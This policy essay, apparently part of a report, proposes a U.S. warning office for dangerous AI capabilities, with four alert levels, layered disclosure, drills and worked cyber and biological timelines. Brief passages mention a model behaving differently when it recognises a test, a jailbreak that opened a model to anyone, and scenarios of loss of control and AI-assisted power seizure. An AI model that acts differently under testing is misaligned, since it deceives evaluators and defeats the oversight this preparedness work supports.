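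In *After Mythos*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino propose making the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) the federal hub for information about AI risks. ODNI coordinates the American intelligence agencies, so it could combine secret reports on foreign models with test results from American ones. It is less suited to warning the public, because few hospitals or software maintainers deal with it and an intelligence agency may want to leave a software flaw unfixed for its own use.

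The Commerce Department's testing center already works with developers and would be a better place for the warning office, with ODNI supplying intelligence. But the Commerce Department also imposed the export controls of June 2026, so Congress would have to give the head of the office a fixed term and the power to issue alerts without the commerce secretary's approval. The center would also need far more staff. Rosen and Covino recommend at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its current budget.

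### Four alert levels

Each level would have a trigger, a set of actions, someone responsible for them and an expiry date. The cheapest actions come first.

| Level | Trigger | Actions | Responsible | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check | A quick test passes the warning threshold | Full test; the warning office hears within a day | Evaluators | 30 days |
| 2. Prepare | The full test confirms the result | Private briefings; operators list exposed systems and test backups; slow preparations begin | CISA for software, the health department for biology | 90 days |
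| 3. Protect | A model passes the danger threshold, but only its developer and chosen partners can use it | The developer restricts access; defenders get the model early; maintainers receive reports of flaws | The developer and the same agencies | 60 days |
| 4. Act now | Attackers have the ability or may get it before protection is ready | Public warning with instructions; a decision within 24 hours on restricting models | The warning office for the warning, the Commerce Department for restrictions | 14 days |

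The office could skip levels. Mythos Preview would probably have reached Level 3 within days of its first internal use, and the Fable 5 jailbreak would have justified Level 4 because anyone could use the model.

Publishing the triggers in advance matters even if experts disagree about exactly where to set them. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* cites experiments in which players had to pool money to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they didn't know where the dangerous threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. A somewhat arbitrary trigger that every developer knows may therefore work better than a more accurate one that each developer interprets for itself.

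### What each recipient learns

The office would write each alert in layers, so that people get what they need to protect themselves and little that would help an attacker. Everyone would learn the alert level, the general kind of ability and what to do. Operators would also learn which software is affected, and maintainers would get the details of the flaw. Only the testers who must reproduce a result would learn how to get the model to show the ability. The public layer of a biological alert would include even less detail, since naming a promising pathogen could help someone choose it.

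Hersman suggests "tear lines", which separate a secret report from a version that officials can pass to people without security clearance. She would also lower the classification automatically after a set time. Some facts will still stay secret. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* supports agencies and companies sharing information with each other but acknowledges that sharing some intelligence would reveal its sources.

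The law can also discourage a company from sharing. Hersman explains that sharing a weapons-related finding can breach export controls and expose a developer to criminal liability. Competing companies that pool information may also breach competition law. She proposes mixing anonymized data inside a government center so that companies don't exchange it directly, and legal protections like those in a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information.

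A central collection of dangerous findings would attract thieves. METR reported two security incidents earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The warning office should keep only the results it needs and leave the methods with the developer and its evaluators.

### Drills, cancellation and review

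Every three months, an evaluator would phone in an invented finding, and observers would record when each person heard about it, made a decision and started to act. One drill a year would come unannounced on a holiday weekend, because that is when the Texas flood struck.

The drills would also test whether experts can arrive in time. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) finds that the vast majority of American AI security experts work outside government, and that hiring and clearance rules prevent the government from bringing them in quickly enough for a crisis. Rosen and Covino propose clearing a reserve corps of experts in advance, and a council would call on them when an incident passed a severity threshold.

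An alert would end on its expiry date unless the office renewed it and gave its reasons. Cancelling one early should take as much evidence as issuing it, because when Chile cancelled its tsunami warning in 2010, people went home and were killed. For a software flaw, the best evidence for cancelling is the share of exposed systems that operators have patched, while a week without attacks proves little. By Hersman's account, Anthropic restored access to its models in June 2026 after an agreement with the government. That is a poor precedent because other developers can't tell from it what they would have to show to end a restriction.

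Within 60 days of each alert, reviewers from outside the office would publish how long every step took. Testers would use better tools to check whether the model had the ability or the alert was a false alarm. They would also retest some models that never set off an alert, because reviewing alerts alone would not show which abilities the office had missed.

### How four existing proposals compare

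Rosen and Covino's proposal for monitoring comes closest to this design. They want indicators that show when models are approaching a dangerous level, tied to responses such as stronger export controls or more money for automated defence. They also want the government to test internal models, since its existing agreements seem to cover only models that companies intend to release. They don't specify values for the indicators.

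Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center that would bring together company and government staff with security clearance and would start with biology. The government knows which groups are trying to obtain weapons, while developers know what their models can do and what suspicious users ask for, so neither can judge the danger well alone. Hersman leaves open which agency would host the center.

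Mengesha's registry deals with what happens after a warning. A public authority would keep a library of crisis scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would file plans for each one. A plan would state what triggers action, what the organisation will do and what resources it has set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Suppose three hospitals plan to call the same security company in a crisis, and the company has staff for only one. The authority could spot the conflict months ahead. An organisation might also post a bond that it loses if it fails to act. Mengesha admits that some organisations may file impressive plans that they can't or won't carry out. Drills would help expose those plans.

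Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, ask what a government must be able to do across many possible crises, without predicting which one will happen. They built 28 scenarios involving cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of control over AI and AI-assisted seizures of power. They listed 65 government capabilities, such as shutting off a model's computing power, but rated only 13, each at most twice, and assigned the ratings themselves, so the results are illustrative. All but one of the 13 generally needed preparation before the crisis. Getting institutions to work together ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only actions able to change the course of a crisis, which favoured containing a deployed model.

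| Proposal | Who decides | What organisations share | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal hub (Rosen and Covino) | ODNI with the Commerce Department's testing center; the White House helps set triggers | Intelligence, test results and industry risk reports | Trigger values, a public warning, a rule for ending alerts |
| Fusion center (Hersman) | Government and companies govern it jointly | Secret threat reports, suspicious use and findings about models | A host agency, alert levels, a rule for ending alerts |
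| Registry (Mengesha) | Each organisation, under its own plan | If-then plans and the resources behind them | Detection, and someone to declare that a trigger has been met |
| Capability-based planning (Mengesha and colleagues) | The government, according to its priorities | Scenarios and ratings | Triggers, and most of the ratings |

The proposals fit together fairly well. The fusion center could handle the secret layer of an alert, the hub's indicators could trigger the alert levels, and the registry could hold the plans for each level. The ratings could show which preparations to fund first. None of the proposals clearly assigns the decision to warn a hospital or the public. The former CISA head comes closer by proposing a weekly council of company experts and security officials, whose assessment would go to one accountable White House official. Meeting weekly would stop findings from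 sitting unread. But the same official could order tests, start an emergency response and take the matter to the president, which would again leave the warning and the pressure for restrictions with one person.

### A cyber alert

Suppose a model becomes able to break into widely used hospital software. Day 0 is the first day skilled testers could have gotten the model to do this. Attackers get a similar model on day 120. All the durations in this example are invented.

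| Step | Days without the arrangement | Days with it |
|---|---|---|
| A quick test finds the ability | 60 | 20 |
| A full test confirms it | 10 | 10 |
| Officials hear of it | 14 | 1 |
| Officials decide to warn | 14 | 2 |
| The warning reaches maintainers | 7 | 2 |
| Maintainers write patches | 30 | 30 |
| Operators patch most exposed systems | 60 | 44 |
| Total | 195 | 109 |

The arrangement moves protection from 75 days late to 11 days early, a gain of 86 days. More frequent testing accounts for 40 of those days, and the faster handover and decision account for another 25. Operators also install patches sooner because they listed their exposed systems at Level 2.

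If attackers get a similar model on day 80 instead, the arrangement finishes 29 days too late. Eliminating the delays in the handover, the decision and the delivery of the warning would save only five days. Halving the time it takes to write and install patches would save 37, so patching would finish on day 72. Frequent testing therefore helps most at first, but once the arrangement is running, patching is the main delay. The government could help by paying for engineers whom small maintainers can call on, and hospitals could agree beforehand which machines they can take out of service.

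If thieves stole the model on day 35, just as maintainers heard about the flaws, no arrangement could get the patches finished in time. Hospitals could still be told through a Level 4 alert to disconnect the affected systems, which takes hours. That would work only if each hospital had already planned how to treat patients without those systems.

### A biological alert

Now suppose a model becomes able to help people with basic training make a dangerous pathogen. The quick test finds this on day 20, but the full test requires a laboratory trial and takes another 60 days. Telling officials, deciding and briefing the agencies takes eight more days, so preparations begin on day 88. Another developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model on day 200. These durations are invented too.

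The developer can restrict its own model within hours. The other defences take longer: 60 days to tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA, 240 days to build a stockpile of masks, and 400 days to add spare capacity for making vaccines.

| When preparations begin | DNA checks | Masks | Vaccine capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the full test (day 88) | 52 days early | 128 days late | 288 days late |
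| After the quick test (day 28) | 112 days early | 68 days late | 228 days late |
| 300 days before that | 412 days early | 232 days early | 72 days early |

The alert gives enough time for only the fastest of the three defences. Biological preparations should begin at Level 1, right after the quick test, because this saves 60 days, but masks and vaccines would still come too late. Officials use only eight days, so having them act faster would help little. Attackers would need time to make a weapon after getting the model, which might leave enough time for masks, but planners shouldn't count on it.

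Starting 300 days earlier would in theory leave enough time, but the alert would be close to a guess because the dangerous model might not exist yet. It makes more sense to build the slow defences now, without waiting for an alert, and use alerts for steps that take days or weeks. Defenders also can't tell from a warning about an ability which pathogen an attacker will choose, so masks and flexible vaccine factories are better early investments than a vaccine against one disease.

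### Testing the comparison with natural hazards

Warnings about AI are more like intelligence warnings than storm warnings, because attackers and rival developers can react to them, just as an enemy who learns of a warning can change its plans. But people can also remove an AI danger, unlike a storm. A developer who is warned early enough can hold back the model or stop training it.

Forecasters have also watched thousands of storms, whereas there is almost no record of dangerous AI models. Mengesha points out that nuclear safety and epidemic control developed over decades of practice, often after disasters, and that AI dangers may be too severe and too fast for people to learn that way. AI dangers are also harder to separate into categories, since a cyberattack could disable a biology laboratory's safety systems. Drills can make up for some of the missing experience by showing how long people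 take to respond, but they can't show how likely a catastrophe is.

Unlike in flood warning, the companies that create AI hazards also control most of the measurements. Epidemics are closer to AI, because a government that reports an outbreak may lose trade and tourists. WHO therefore accepts reports from other sources and can demand a reply from the government within 24 hours. The warning office could likewise give a developer a day to answer when an employee, a customer or an outside researcher reports a dangerous ability.

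Finally, an AI hazard may stay hidden. A model can behave differently when it recognises a test, and a company can withhold evidence. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment, and much of it had several plausible interpretations that readers couldn't weigh. Some developers won't let evaluators in at all. Evaluators in San Francisco can't directly observe a secret project in China the way the National Hurricane Center can see every storm in the Atlantic. Rosen and Covino think Chinese models are seven to eight months behind and want intelligence agencies to track the gap.

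These differences weaken the methods for estimating probabilities and setting thresholds more than they weaken the lessons about how people respond to warnings. For example, a hospital manager who doesn't know who can approve an emergency repair will lose the same amount of time whether a person or a model found the flaw.

### Power, secrecy and racing

A warning office would know the most dangerous abilities of every major developer's models. Officials could use that knowledge for their own cyberattacks, or use alerts to favour one company over another. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that if civilian agencies can't handle AI threats, the military and intelligence agencies may take over. Both tend towards secrecy and central control, and might test models where neither companies nor the public could challenge the results.

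The best reply is that governments will respond to dangerous models anyway, and an office with published rules offers more protections than decisions improvised in secret. Giving one body the power to warn and another the power to restrict limits what either can do alone. Hersman would also keep her center out of spying and law enforcement. Her plan to let companies help govern the center is riskier, because they might block alerts about their own products. Mengesha's independent panel with rotating members seems safer for setting the triggers.

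None of this shows the public whether the office is suppressing an alert. Publishing the current level every month, even when it hasn't changed, would at least force officials to lie openly if they wanted to hide one. Sharing results with Britain's AI Security Institute would also let a second government notice a missing alert. Companies might object to giving another country their secrets, but the institute already tests their models.

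The other serious objection is that a warning about automated research could speed up a race, with rivals spending more and testing less to catch up. Keeping the warning secret might not prevent this, because staff change jobs and competitors can study a released model. Secrecy would also keep the warning from people who want to slow the race. NPR reports that METR's findings on Anthropic led some people to call for new regulation.

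Mengesha's registry is a better answer. If every developer had filed its commitments for Level 3, a company that slowed down would know what its rivals had promised. But a developer that expects others to cheat still has a reason to keep going, so those promises need checking. Embedded evaluators could check whether each company had slowed down, but only if all the leading developers let them in.

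The developers racing each other are also the people who could do most to reduce the danger from automated research. The office could therefore alert all of them and the responsible officials at the same time, and set a date by which each company must show its evaluators that it has carried out its plan. Until the companies have agreed on such a plan, an alert might do more to start a race than to slow one.
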